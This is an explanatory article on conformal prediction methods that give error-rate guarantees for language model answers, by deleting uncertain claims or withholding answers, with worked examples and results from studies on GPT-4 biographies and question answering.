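# Conformal guarantees for language model answers: editing the text or withholding it

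## How calibration data can guarantee an error rate for generated text

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for attaching an error rate to a model's output. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress that these methods need no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed them from the late 1990s onward. The textbook applications have short answers, such as the label of an image or tomorrow's temperature, but researchers have more recently applied the methods to large language models, which can give fluent but wrong answers. The user chooses a target error rate, written α, so a target of 90% reliability means α = 0.10. People then check the model's outputs on a calibration set of a few dozen to a few thousand example questions, and a short calculation turns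 the results into a threshold for new questions.

In its original form, the method returns a set of possible answers. For example, it might give a photograph three candidate labels, one of which is very probably right. This is difficult for text because nobody can list all possible answers to an open question. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead sample answers until the collection very probably contains an acceptable one. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) object in *Conformal Alignment* that the user must still work out which answer is acceptable. Most later methods therefore aim to return a single text, and they either edit a doubtful answer or withhold it.

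Some methods edit the model's answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete claims that look uncertain, where a claim is one statement that a person can check separately. Other editing methods make claims vaguer or draw a fresh answer. Selection methods release the answers that are likely to be sound, unchanged, and withhold the rest, which can go to human experts in the scheme of Gui and colleagues. Gui and colleagues argue that editing risks making responses vague, whereas selection preserves all the information in the original. That is true of the released answers, but selection leaves some readers with no answer from the model, while editing removes a little from the answers many readers get.

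Papers in this field often describe the released text as "safe", usually meaning free of false claims. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, safety means a low rate of hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) among the answers a system accepts. Fewer papers address toxic or harmful text. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) deals with toxic responses, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) with bounds on the risk of harmful output. The same statistics work for both kinds of safety, since only the checkers' labels change, but a guarantee of one doesn't cover the other. Text can be harmful without containing a false claim, as with accurate instructions for making a poison or an insult, which may make no claim at all.

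### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction as the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It is called "split" because one set of data is used to train the model and another to set the threshold.

Suppose a filter deletes every claim whose estimated reliability is below a threshold λ. At a very low λ everything passes, and at a very high λ nothing does. For each of n calibration questions, a checker marks the false claims in the model's answer. The answer then gets a score: the lowest threshold from which onward the filtered text contains no error. If its only false claim has a reliability of 0.6, the filter must be set just above 0.6. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest score possible. Now sort the n scores from smallest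 to largest and take the k-th, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. That score becomes the threshold for every new answer.

The proof counts ranks. Adding the new question to the calibration questions gives n + 1 scores, which we assume are all different. If the questions arrived in random order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. When it happens, the threshold is strict enough for the new answer, and the filtered text contains no error. Mohri and Hashimoto prove their guarantee for language model text this way. They also show that, if a stricter filter never brings an error back, the chance of an error-free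 text is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the rule is not much stricter than necessary.

Because of the "+ 1", the formula selects the 91st smallest score when there are 100 calibration examples and the target is 90%. The 90th would give a probability of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The "+ 1" also limits how low an error rate one can usefully set. With 99 examples the lowest is 1%; below that, k is larger than n and no calibration score is high enough.

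"In random order" stands for an assumption called exchangeability. The n + 1 examples are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution, so no statistical test could detect whether the new example had been swapped with a calibration example. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable examples need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes/no variables that tend to disagree, where the outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The variables depend on each other, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

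For a language model, developers should draw the calibration questions at random from the same stream as the questions the system will face, and they should fix the scoring rule before calibration. Tuning the rule on the calibration answers makes those answers look better than new ones will, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) combines several reliability scores into one and keeps the guarantee by fitting the combination on separate data.

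### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction deals with errors that either happen or do not. Many errors come in degrees: a summary may miss a tenth of the important findings or half of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and does not rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Their rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

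(n/(n + 1)) · (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 examples, with the new example assigned the maximum possible loss because its actual loss is unknown.

To see why this works, suppose the new example's loss were known at every threshold. One could then find λ′, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ equals that average and is at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with B, which is at least as large, so it chooses a threshold at least as strict as λ′. Because the loss never rises with strictness, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

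Suppose n = 99, α = 0.10, and the loss is 1 if the released text contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. If e of the filtered calibration answers still contain a false claim at threshold λ, the left-hand side is e/100 + 1/100. This must not exceed 0.10, so e can be at most 9. The user therefore chooses the lowest threshold at which no more than 9 of the 99 filtered answers contain a false claim.

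Split conformal prediction gives the same threshold as risk control. Here k = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Exactly 9 answers have higher scores and would need a stricter filter than they get. The two rules always agree when the loss is 0/1, so split conformal prediction is a special case of risk control.

A small calibration set makes the rule slightly stricter. At α = 0.10, the average calibration loss can be as high as 9.91% with 1,000 examples, but only 8.2% with 50. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the average loss was very close to the target. One experiment used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and measured loss by how poorly the best candidate answer overlapped with the reference answers. With 2,500 calibration questions and a target of 0.30, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.2996.

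The loss must not rise as the filter deletes more claims, and some definitions of error break this condition. A loss that records whether the text contains at least one false claim meets it, because deleting claims cannot make an error-free text faulty. But the share of remaining claims that are false can rise. If a text has two true claims and one false one, deleting a true one raises the share from a third to a half.

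Selection has the same difficulty. Suppose a system releases ten answers, one of them wrong. If a stricter threshold withholds five of the correct answers, the error rate among released answers doubles from 10% to 20%. One can avoid this by counting a loss only when the system releases a wrong answer. That loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but controlling it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is rarely what a reader wants to know. A system that answers one question in five, and gets half of those wrong, meets a 10% target by this measure.

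How badly can the rule fail if one ignores the condition? Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the expected loss comes as close as one likes to B, whatever the target. For selection, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, recovers a weaker guarantee. He takes the lowest threshold at which the calibration error among released answers meets the target, and shows that the error rate among new released answers is at most

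α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1).

Here K is the largest number of places that dropping a single example moves the threshold in the ranking of answers, and E[K] is its average. K should be small if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. With 99 examples, a 10% target and an average K of 1, the extra term is 1.8 percentage points. The user has to estimate E[K], for example by resampling the data. Gui and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsound answers among those released.

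### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is usually marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over questions and over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the averaging over questions with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one meets the 90% target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that the trustworthiness of a claim filter may likewise vary with the subject of the response, so a system could do very well on famous people and badly on obscure ones. One can calibrate separately for each group if each has enough checked examples, but a guarantee for every individual question is impossible in general.

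The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one. A set that happens to contain easy questions can lead to a lax threshold. When scores have no ties, the true success rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples for most purposes, and report that with a 90% target the true rate then typically lies between 88% and 92%. With 99 examples and the same target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a true rate of 85% would be unlucky but not very surprising.

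Text experiments have often had to use small calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset and repeatedly split them in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits, though much of that variation must come from testing on only 25 answers. Quach and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, under which the error rate stays below the target for all but a small chosen fraction δ of calibration sets. This usually requires a stricter threshold.

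The guarantee covers only what the checkers count as errors, and the mathematics works for any definition. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many mistakes in earlier labels by crowd workers that they did the checking themselves, using Google. They counted subjective statements as correct and unverifiable ones as errors, and someone who decided otherwise would get a different threshold from the same answers. Automatic labels take less work but are cruder. In their question-answering tests, Gui and colleagues accepted an answer if it scored at least 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with the wrong date in an otherwise matching sentence could easily pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their own word-matching measure marks down correct answers that are phrased differently from the reference.

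Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to break after deployment, when users ask about things that the calibration questions did not cover. Kotte calibrated thresholds for withholding answers on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's average error before any withholding was above the target. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum, over all calibration examples, of the statistical distance between that example's distribution and the new one's. With 99 examples and a 0/1 loss, a distance of just 0.01 for each example adds 0.99 to the bound, which makes it useless, though the actual increase in error may be far smaller. If only the mix of questions has changed, and the change is known, giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble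 the new questions restores the guarantee.

The guarantee does not ensure that the output is useful. It holds even if the reliability scores are random numbers, in which case the filter deletes true and false claims alike until few enough errors remain. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be so high that the remaining text is uninformative or empty. Their proof relies on the filter being able to return empty text, because some setting must be certain to produce no error, and an answer with no claims has a loss of zero. A filter that always returns empty text therefore meets any target α. Two methods that both reach 90% can differ enormously in how much true text they keep, which depends almost entirely on how well their scores separate true claims from false ones.

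## Deleting uncertain claims from GPT-4's answers

Claim deletion began with Mohri and Hashimoto of Stanford University, who presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Earlier conformal methods had covered single words, multiple-choice answers or collections of sampled texts, but Mohri and Hashimoto wanted a guarantee for one ordinary piece of prose. They observed that a language model is often right, and confident, about parts of its answer. For example, a model that guesses a journalist's birthday may still be reliable about which newspaper he wrote for, so one can delete the birthday and keep the newspaper. Their method needs only the model's text, not its internal probabilities, so they could test it on GPT-4, a commercial model from OpenAI.

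### Correctness as coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the right answer, whereas a reader wants to know that a text is correct. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but the reverse does not hold. They count an answer y as correct if a reference text, y*, entails it. They then give each answer an entailment set,

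E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y},

which contains all the statements from which y follows. The reference y* belongs to this set exactly when it entails y, which is to say when y is correct. So if the set contains the reference with probability at least 1 − α, the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

One of the paper's examples asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The entailment set of "in Idaho" contains every place in Idaho, so it leaves out the farm. The set of "in Kentucky" contains every place in Kentucky, including the farm, and the set of "in the United States" is larger still. An answer that makes no claim follows from any statement, so its set contains every statement and it can never be wrong. Making an answer vaguer is therefore like adding candidates to a conformal prediction set, because it raises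 the chance of covering the truth but tells the reader less.

These sets are far too large to list, but they appear only in the proof, and the reader sees a single text. The reference can be broad, such as the Wikipedia pages on a subject or even everything one can find through Google. The method only needs a person or program to judge, yes or no, whether the reference supports a statement.

### The algorithm

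The proof works for any procedure that makes an answer vaguer in steps and can end in an empty text. Mohri and Hashimoto delete claims, starting with those that have the lowest claim scores. They set the threshold as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers each of n calibration questions, and a second GPT-4 prompt splits each answer into small, independent claims.
2. A scoring rule gives each claim a number, with higher numbers for claims that are more likely to be true.
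3. A person marks each claim as true or false. The highest score among an answer's false claims is its safe threshold.
4. The k-th smallest of the n safe thresholds, with k as in split conformal prediction, becomes the threshold for all new answers.

For a new question, GPT-4 again writes an answer and splits it into claims, which the same rule scores. The filter deletes claims that score below the threshold, and a final GPT-4 prompt merges the rest into prose, with no person checking the new answer.

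Suppose claims are scored from 0 to 5, and the highest-scoring false claim in each of nine calibration answers scores 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. For α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the 8th value, 4. For α = 0.1, k = 9, so the threshold is the 9th value, 5. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, a new answer whose five claims score 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 keeps two claims at α = 0.2 and none at α = 0.1.

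At α = 0.1, every claim would be deleted from every answer, because no claim can score above 5. This happens because of a single false claim in the calibration set. If that claim had scored 4, the threshold would have been 4 at both targets, and the new answer would have kept two claims both times. A larger calibration set makes it less likely that one claim will have this much effect.

Finer scores also help keep more claims. Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims that score at or above the threshold, after adding tiny random numbers to the scores so that no two are equal. When their scores are whole numbers, they break ties with a second score before adding the random numbers. In the example, the second score would rank the claims that scored 5, and any ranked above the false one would survive.

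The guarantee concerns the whole filtered answer, so an answer with one false claim in twenty counts as a failure, just like an answer with twenty false claims. A 90% target does not mean that 90% of the claims are true, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies the same filter to answers based on retrieved documents, explicitly warns against reading it that way.

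Splitting the answer into claims also reduces the work of checking. The checker judges each claim once, rather than generally having to judge every text that the filter might produce from the answer at every threshold. If the scoring rule is already fixed, the checker can start with the highest-scoring claim, work down, and stop at the first false one, because lower-scoring claims don't affect the safe threshold.

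### Scoring the claims

Mohri and Hashimoto compare four claim scores that one can compute for a new answer. Two are simple baselines. Random scoring gives each claim a random number. Order scoring gives the j-th of n claims a score of n − j, so the filter removes claims from the end of the answer first. This would work well if models tended to begin with their most reliable facts.

The prompt that splits the answer into claims also has GPT-4 rate its confidence in each one from 0 to 1. On the prompt's scale, a 1 is an obvious fact, such as that the Earth is round, and a 0 is a claim that is very obscure or hard for anyone to know, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. GPT-4 is therefore partly rating how well known a claim is, so a correct but obscure birthday should get a low score and a popular misconception could get a high one.

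Frequency scoring compares the answer with five more that GPT-4 generates for the same question at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets the content vary. Another prompt checks whether each new answer supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim in the original. The score is the number of new answers in which the claim appears, and GPT-4's confidence breaks ties. If a model is making up a date, it will probably produce a different one next time, whereas a date it has learned from many documents should recur. However, a mistake the model makes every time also gets the highest score.

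Frequency scoring is also expensive because each question takes 13 calls to the model: one for the answer, one to split it into claims, five for new answers, five to compare those answers with the claims, and one to merge the remaining claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) name the time and money spent on repeated sampling as a drawback of such methods.

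Mohri and Hashimoto also include an oracle score, which gives every true claim a 1 and every false claim a 0, so a filter that uses it deletes only false claims. Nobody could use the oracle in practice, because it requires already knowing which claims in a new answer are true. But comparing it with a real score shows how much true text the filter deletes because the real score is imperfect.

Scores for detecting false claims were still far from perfect in 2026. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested six scores on three open models. All six use the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which users of commercial models often cannot see. The researchers measured how well each score identifies false claims by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for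 a perfect score and roughly the share of false claims for a random one. On Mistral 7B, Claim Conditioned Probability did best, with 0.360 against 0.189 for random scoring. This score, which is designed to exclude uncertainty about wording and about which claim comes next, also came first on the other two models. Pointwise mutual information did no better than chance on any of the three.

### Merging the surviving claims

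The shortcut of checking claims one at a time assumes that the text merged in the last step is correct exactly when every claim in it is correct. The merging prompt must not add a claim, drop one or change the meaning of one, so Mohri and Hashimoto tell GPT-4 to use only the claims provided. They also describe a version that doesn't need this assumption but takes more work. The checker reads a merged text made from the top claim, then one made from the top two, and so on until an error appears.

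In the paper's own examples, the merged text departs slightly from the claims that the filter kept. One MATH problem asks for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly simplified i⁻²⁵ to i instead of −i, and so gave 3i as the sum. The filter deleted that step and the sum. The merged answer then says that the expression equals i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is true but was not in GPT-4's original answer. In the biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian high jumper, the filter removed the sentence about his childhood polio, but the merged text still says that he took up the sport "despite his condition".

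These slips are harmless, but a merging prompt that adds true steps can also add false ones. The measured results would not include such errors, because Mohri and Hashimoto counted errors in the surviving claims and not in the merged prose. They suggest printing the claims next to the text so that users can compare the two.

Judging claims separately also works better for biographies than for proofs, because a step in a proof can be worthless without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem.

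### Results on three datasets

Mohri and Hashimoto took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They used names of people from FActScore, a benchmark for factual accuracy, and had GPT-4 write their biographies. They also used search queries from Natural Questions and mathematics problems from MATH. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled all the claims before running any experiment, so the results could not influence the labels.

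They tested the guarantee by randomly splitting each dataset in half 1,000 times. With 25 calibration answers, the threshold is the 21st smallest value for an 80% target and the 24th for a 90% target. The average share of test answers with no false claims followed the target closely on all three datasets.

Individual splits varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This roughly matches the theoretical values for splits of this size, which are about 0.11 for an 80% target and 0.07 for a 90% target. About half of the variance comes from the calibration set, so a user who calibrates once on 25 answers with an 80% target can expect the true rate to differ from the target by typically seven or eight percentage points.

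They measured how much text remains after deletion by leaving out one answer at a time and calibrating on the other 49. Frequency scoring did especially well, and its approximate results are below.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

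The figures in the paper's introduction are slightly different. The biographies start at 30%, Natural Questions rises from 78% to 93%, and MATH rises from 75% to 95%. With 50 answers per dataset, five percentage points is only two or three answers, so these numbers are too imprecise for the discrepancy to matter much.

Raising the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points meant deleting a tenth of the claims on MATH and a quarter on Natural Questions, where the gain amounts to seven or eight of the 50 answers. Some of the claims deleted on Natural Questions were true. Asked about the Greek goddess of spring growth, for example, GPT-4 correctly named Persephone and mentioned that Hades abducted her. The filter deleted the claim about the abduction, although it is a standard part of the myth.

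With an 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that this is quite different from refusing to answer hard questions, which would leave some biographies whole and delete others entirely. The biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, is a good example. GPT-4 wrote that he

- was a journalist, author and lecturer;
- was born on July 30, 1942, in Toronto;
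- was best known as a senior writer for The Globe and Mail, where he covered national and international news;
- had written several books on Canadian politics and history, and had taught journalism at several universities;
- was a three-time nominee for the Governor General's Award, a literary prize.

The filtered version leaves out the birth details and the award, and keeps everything else. It still gives readers a good idea of who Valpy is. But Valpy was born in Toronto in 1942, so the filter also deleted some true information.

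Other biographies came out worse. GPT-4 had called Zelma Wilson a pioneer of solar energy in buildings, but the filter left only the statement that she was an American architect. Gui and colleagues object to this kind of vagueness. For the name John Estes, GPT-4 had listed four different people and said that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered text describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so the reader no longer learns that there might be others. The biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, lost every claim. In such cases the merging prompt tells GPT-4 to say that it does not know enough, and here GPT-4 recommended a search engine. Empty answers also occur in later tests with retrieved documents, and *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise stresses that the effectiveness of such filters depends critically on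 the scores.

If users would rather have every answer shortened by a similar amount, they can replace each claim's score with its rank within the answer, divided by the number of claims. A threshold of 0.5 then removes about the lower-ranked half of the claims in every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto found that using ranks made the share of deleted claims much more uniform, but somewhat higher on average. Even an answer whose claims are all reliable loses its lowest-ranked ones.

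GPT-4's low starting point on biographies dates from the winter of 2023–24. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates on FActScore for models without web access. The rate was 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. These are shares of claims. If 3.7% of claims are false and errors are independent, a biography with 20 claims has a 47% chance of containing no errors. Real errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, which would raise the share of error-free biographies. Even so, a model that is right about 96% of its claims could fall well short of an 80% target for whole biographies.

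### Allowing a few false claims

To keep more text, Mohri and Hashimoto also consider tolerating a small share of errors, which they call partial factuality. The user chooses a fraction a, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least that fraction of the surviving claims are true. Only the safe threshold changes. It is now the lowest threshold at and above which the surviving claims always meet the fraction a. With a = 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH, the filter deleted only slightly fewer claims than when every surviving claim had to be true.

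The reason is probably the phrase "from which onward", because a stricter filter can lower the share of true claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims, and the only false one has the highest score. Unfiltered, the answer is 90% true. But a very strict filter would leave only the false claim, so the safe threshold has to be above that claim's score, as it does under the original rule.

More generally, if the first false claim ranks k-th by score, then when only the top k claims survive, a fraction (k − 1)/k of them is true. The relaxed rule makes a difference only if this fraction is at least a. The first false claim therefore has to rank fourth or lower for a = 0.7, fifth or lower for a = 0.8, and tenth or lower for a = 0.9. Many answers to Natural Questions have fewer than ten claims.

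*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, limits a similar quantity, the average share of false claims per response. It estimates the error at each threshold separately, adds a safety margin, and picks the least strict threshold that meets the target, rather than relying on a steadily falling loss. As with Quach and colleagues, the guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

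The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average, and keeping it small takes a lot of data. For δ = 0.1 and n calibration examples, the margin is √(ln 10 / 2n), which is about 3.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples. With 100 it is 10.7 points, so a 10% target would be out of reach even if the calibration answers contained no errors. Picking from many thresholds requires a bound that covers all of them at once, which separate bounds for each threshold do not provide. According to *IntroConformal*, tests at α = δ = 0.1 limit the error across all thresholds only to 17%.

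### One threshold for every answer

The method has drawn two main criticisms, apart from the sampling it requires. Noh and colleagues object that an answer's safe threshold depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. If the scoring rule badly overrates that claim, the answer needs a very strict filter, however well the rule scored the other claims. They argue that this makes calibration sensitive to scoring errors and causes the filter to delete many true claims. The nine-answer example above shows the problem at its worst. With more calibration answers, a few extreme scores do no harm, but the threshold still depends on how the rule scores the most convincing false claims.

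They propose a filter that sorts an answer's claims by the estimated chance that each is true, and keeps adding claims while the product of these chances stays above a calibrated threshold. With estimates of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three claims. Unlike a cut-off applied to each claim separately, the product accounts for the number of claims. Twenty claims that each have a 95% chance of being true would all pass a cut-off of 0.9, yet if errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36%. Calibration still finds the point where the first false claim drops out, but the score at that point now reflects all the claims ranked above it. In their experiments, which also combined scores from several models and calibrated separately for each group of questions, the filter kept substantially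 more text than the original method.

The other criticism is that the filter applies the same threshold to every topic. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested this on texts about inventions and landmarks written by Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o to label the claims. They calibrated one threshold on both topics together and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The filter met its target overall, but too few of the landmark texts were free of errors. Texts about inventions were error-free more often than the target required, so the filter deleted more from them than necessary. A threshold that varied with the question brought both topics closer to the target.

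## Allowing more errors on hard questions to keep more text

Cherian and colleagues, statisticians at Stanford University, had already proposed a varying threshold at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. They find that claim deletion's guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail for particular topics, and that the filter removes many true claims because claim scores are imperfect.

Noh and colleagues later measured how uneven the results can be. They filtered biographies with a single threshold and an 80% target, and grouped the people by page views. Among the least-viewed people, 74% of the filtered texts contained no false claim, compared with 85% among the most-viewed.

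To illustrate the loss of true text, Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. It answered that adults aged 50 and older should get two doses, two to six months apart, once in their lifetime. With a 90% target, the original filter deletes nearly all of this answer.

Making the guarantee hold for every topic tends to remove more text, because hard topics need stricter filtering. Cherian and colleagues therefore let both the threshold and the promised error rate vary between questions, and they train the claim score to keep more text.

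### Fitting a threshold to the prompt

The original filter uses a high quantile of the calibration answers' safe thresholds for all new answers. Cherian and colleagues instead predict the quantile from features of the prompt and response, written X, which might include the topic or the length. They fit a function g(X) by quantile regression, which minimises a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For an answer with safe threshold S, the loss is

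(1 − α)(S − g) if S is above g, and α(g − S) if S is below g.

With α = 0.10, a threshold that is too low incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose that g is a single constant. Raising g slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each answer whose safe threshold is above g, and increases it at a rate of 0.1 for each answer whose safe threshold is below. These changes cancel when one answer in ten has a safe threshold above g, so the best constant is the 90th percentile of the safe thresholds, much as in split conformal prediction.

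If g can also move up or down for each topic, the same balance has to hold within each topic. Topics may overlap. A biography of a female athlete would get one adjustment for women and another for athletes, and the regression fits both so that the balance holds within each topic.

A function fitted only to the calibration answers would suit them better than it suits a new answer. To avoid this, Cherian and colleagues build on a procedure that Gibbs and co-authors published in 2023:

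1. Guess a value S for the new answer's safe threshold, which nobody knows yet.
2. Fit g to all n + 1 answers, including the new one with its guessed value.
3. Check whether the fitted threshold for the new answer is at least S.
4. Repeat for other guesses, and filter at the largest S that passes.

The fit treats all n + 1 answers alike, so exchangeability applies to them as before. If the true safe threshold is among the guesses that pass, the largest passing guess is at least as high, so the filtered text has no errors. The filter can be slightly too strict, but a little randomisation makes the guarantee exact.

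### Which groups the guarantee covers

Let Z be 1 if the filtered text contains no false claim and 0 otherwise. The procedure guarantees that

E[f(X) · (Z − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f that the regression could use. If f is 1 for questions about medication and 0 for all others, the equation means that filtered answers about medication are free of errors with probability exactly 1 − α. If f is the length of the answer, the guarantee holds when longer answers count for proportionally more. It does not follow that long answers meet the target on their own.

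Even including every possible feature would not give a guarantee for each prompt without further assumptions, as Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, which uses the same kind of threshold to choose among sampled answers. However many answers people check, there could be a small group of questions, none of them represented in the checked data, where the model gets everything wrong. A method that guaranteed 90% in every such group, whatever the data, would have to delete almost everything.

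Even an ordinary group with its own threshold and a 90% target needs at least nine calibration answers before the filter can keep any text.

A group that the user leaves out has no protection and may even do worse than before. Noh and colleagues tested this on a medical dataset with an 80% target, dividing the questions into requests for information, interpretation and action. The shares of error-free texts were 81%, 80% and 79% with a single threshold, and 76%, 84% and 85% with Cherian and colleagues' method. Noh and colleagues argue that such categories depend on meaning, which the simple features in the regression do not capture well.

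### Choosing an error rate for each prompt

A threshold that varies by topic can still delete most of an answer. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target error rate depend on the prompt too, replacing α in the pinball loss with a function α(X). In their experiments with language models, they chose α(X) so that answers should keep at least 70% of their claims. For the shingles question, this lowers the promised probability of an error-free text from 90% to 63%, but the method keeps almost the whole answer.

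The regression then estimates a different quantile for each kind of prompt. When α(X) is 0.37, it estimates a threshold strict enough for 63% of similar answers. The rule that sets α(X) must come from data other than the calibration answers, for the same reason that the scoring rule must.

A user receives the filtered text together with a probability, p = 1 − α(X), that it contains no false claim. The guarantee is that these probabilities are calibrated, in the sense in which a weather forecast is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. For any group of prompts and any band of probabilities that the user specified beforehand,

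P(no false claim | p in the band, prompt in the group) = E[p | p in the band, prompt in the group].

Suppose 200 answers about medication have probabilities between 60% and 65%, with an average of 62%. About 124 should then be free of errors and about 76 should contain at least one false claim, but a reader can't tell from the guarantee which answers are which.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A system that attached "70%" to every answer would be calibrated if 70% of its answers were sound, but readers couldn't use its numbers to decide which answers to trust more. Checking calibration within groups catches some of these cases. If 85% of answers about famous people were sound but only 55% of answers about obscure people were, a system that attached 70% to both would fail the check.

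The amount of text kept has no such guarantee. The rule meets the 70% goal only approximately, and some answers will lose more text than the goal allows.

The user also can't adjust the filter until enough text remains and then read off the error rate, because the proof requires a rule fixed in advance. Two papers on conformal prediction in general use e-values to allow the error level to be chosen after seeing the data. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts with a limit on the size of the output and lets the data determine the error level. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a neural network to set the error level for each example, trading it off against output size.

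E-values give a weaker guarantee. If each example carries a penalty of 1/α when the method errs and 0 otherwise, where α is the level chosen for that example, the average penalty is at most 1. If half the examples have a stated error rate of 10% and the other half 50%, the method could err on 20% of the first half and none of the second, and the average penalty would still be exactly 1. Calibration within bands, as Cherian and colleagues define it, would not allow the "10%" examples to have a true error rate of 20%.

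### Learning the claim score

A better claim score can keep more text without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues combine four candidate scores and learn their weights to retain as many claims as possible after calibration. They call this conditional boosting.

The method adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which requires calculating how a small change in a weight affects retention. The change alters the claim scores, which alter the safe thresholds of the calibration answers, which alter the fitted threshold for a new answer. Cherian and colleagues prove that this fitted threshold is differentiable under mild assumptions, even though quantiles depend on the order of the data, and they give an efficient way to calculate the derivative. A quantile regression normally passes exactly through as many data points as it has coefficients. A tiny change in the weights moves those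 points without changing which ones they are, so the change in the threshold follows from a set of linear equations.

Cherian and colleagues include the conditional procedure in the training because training that has to meet only the average target can keep more text by allowing many errors in one group. Lower error rates in the other groups then offset them. They report that scores trained this way can do badly on particular groups.

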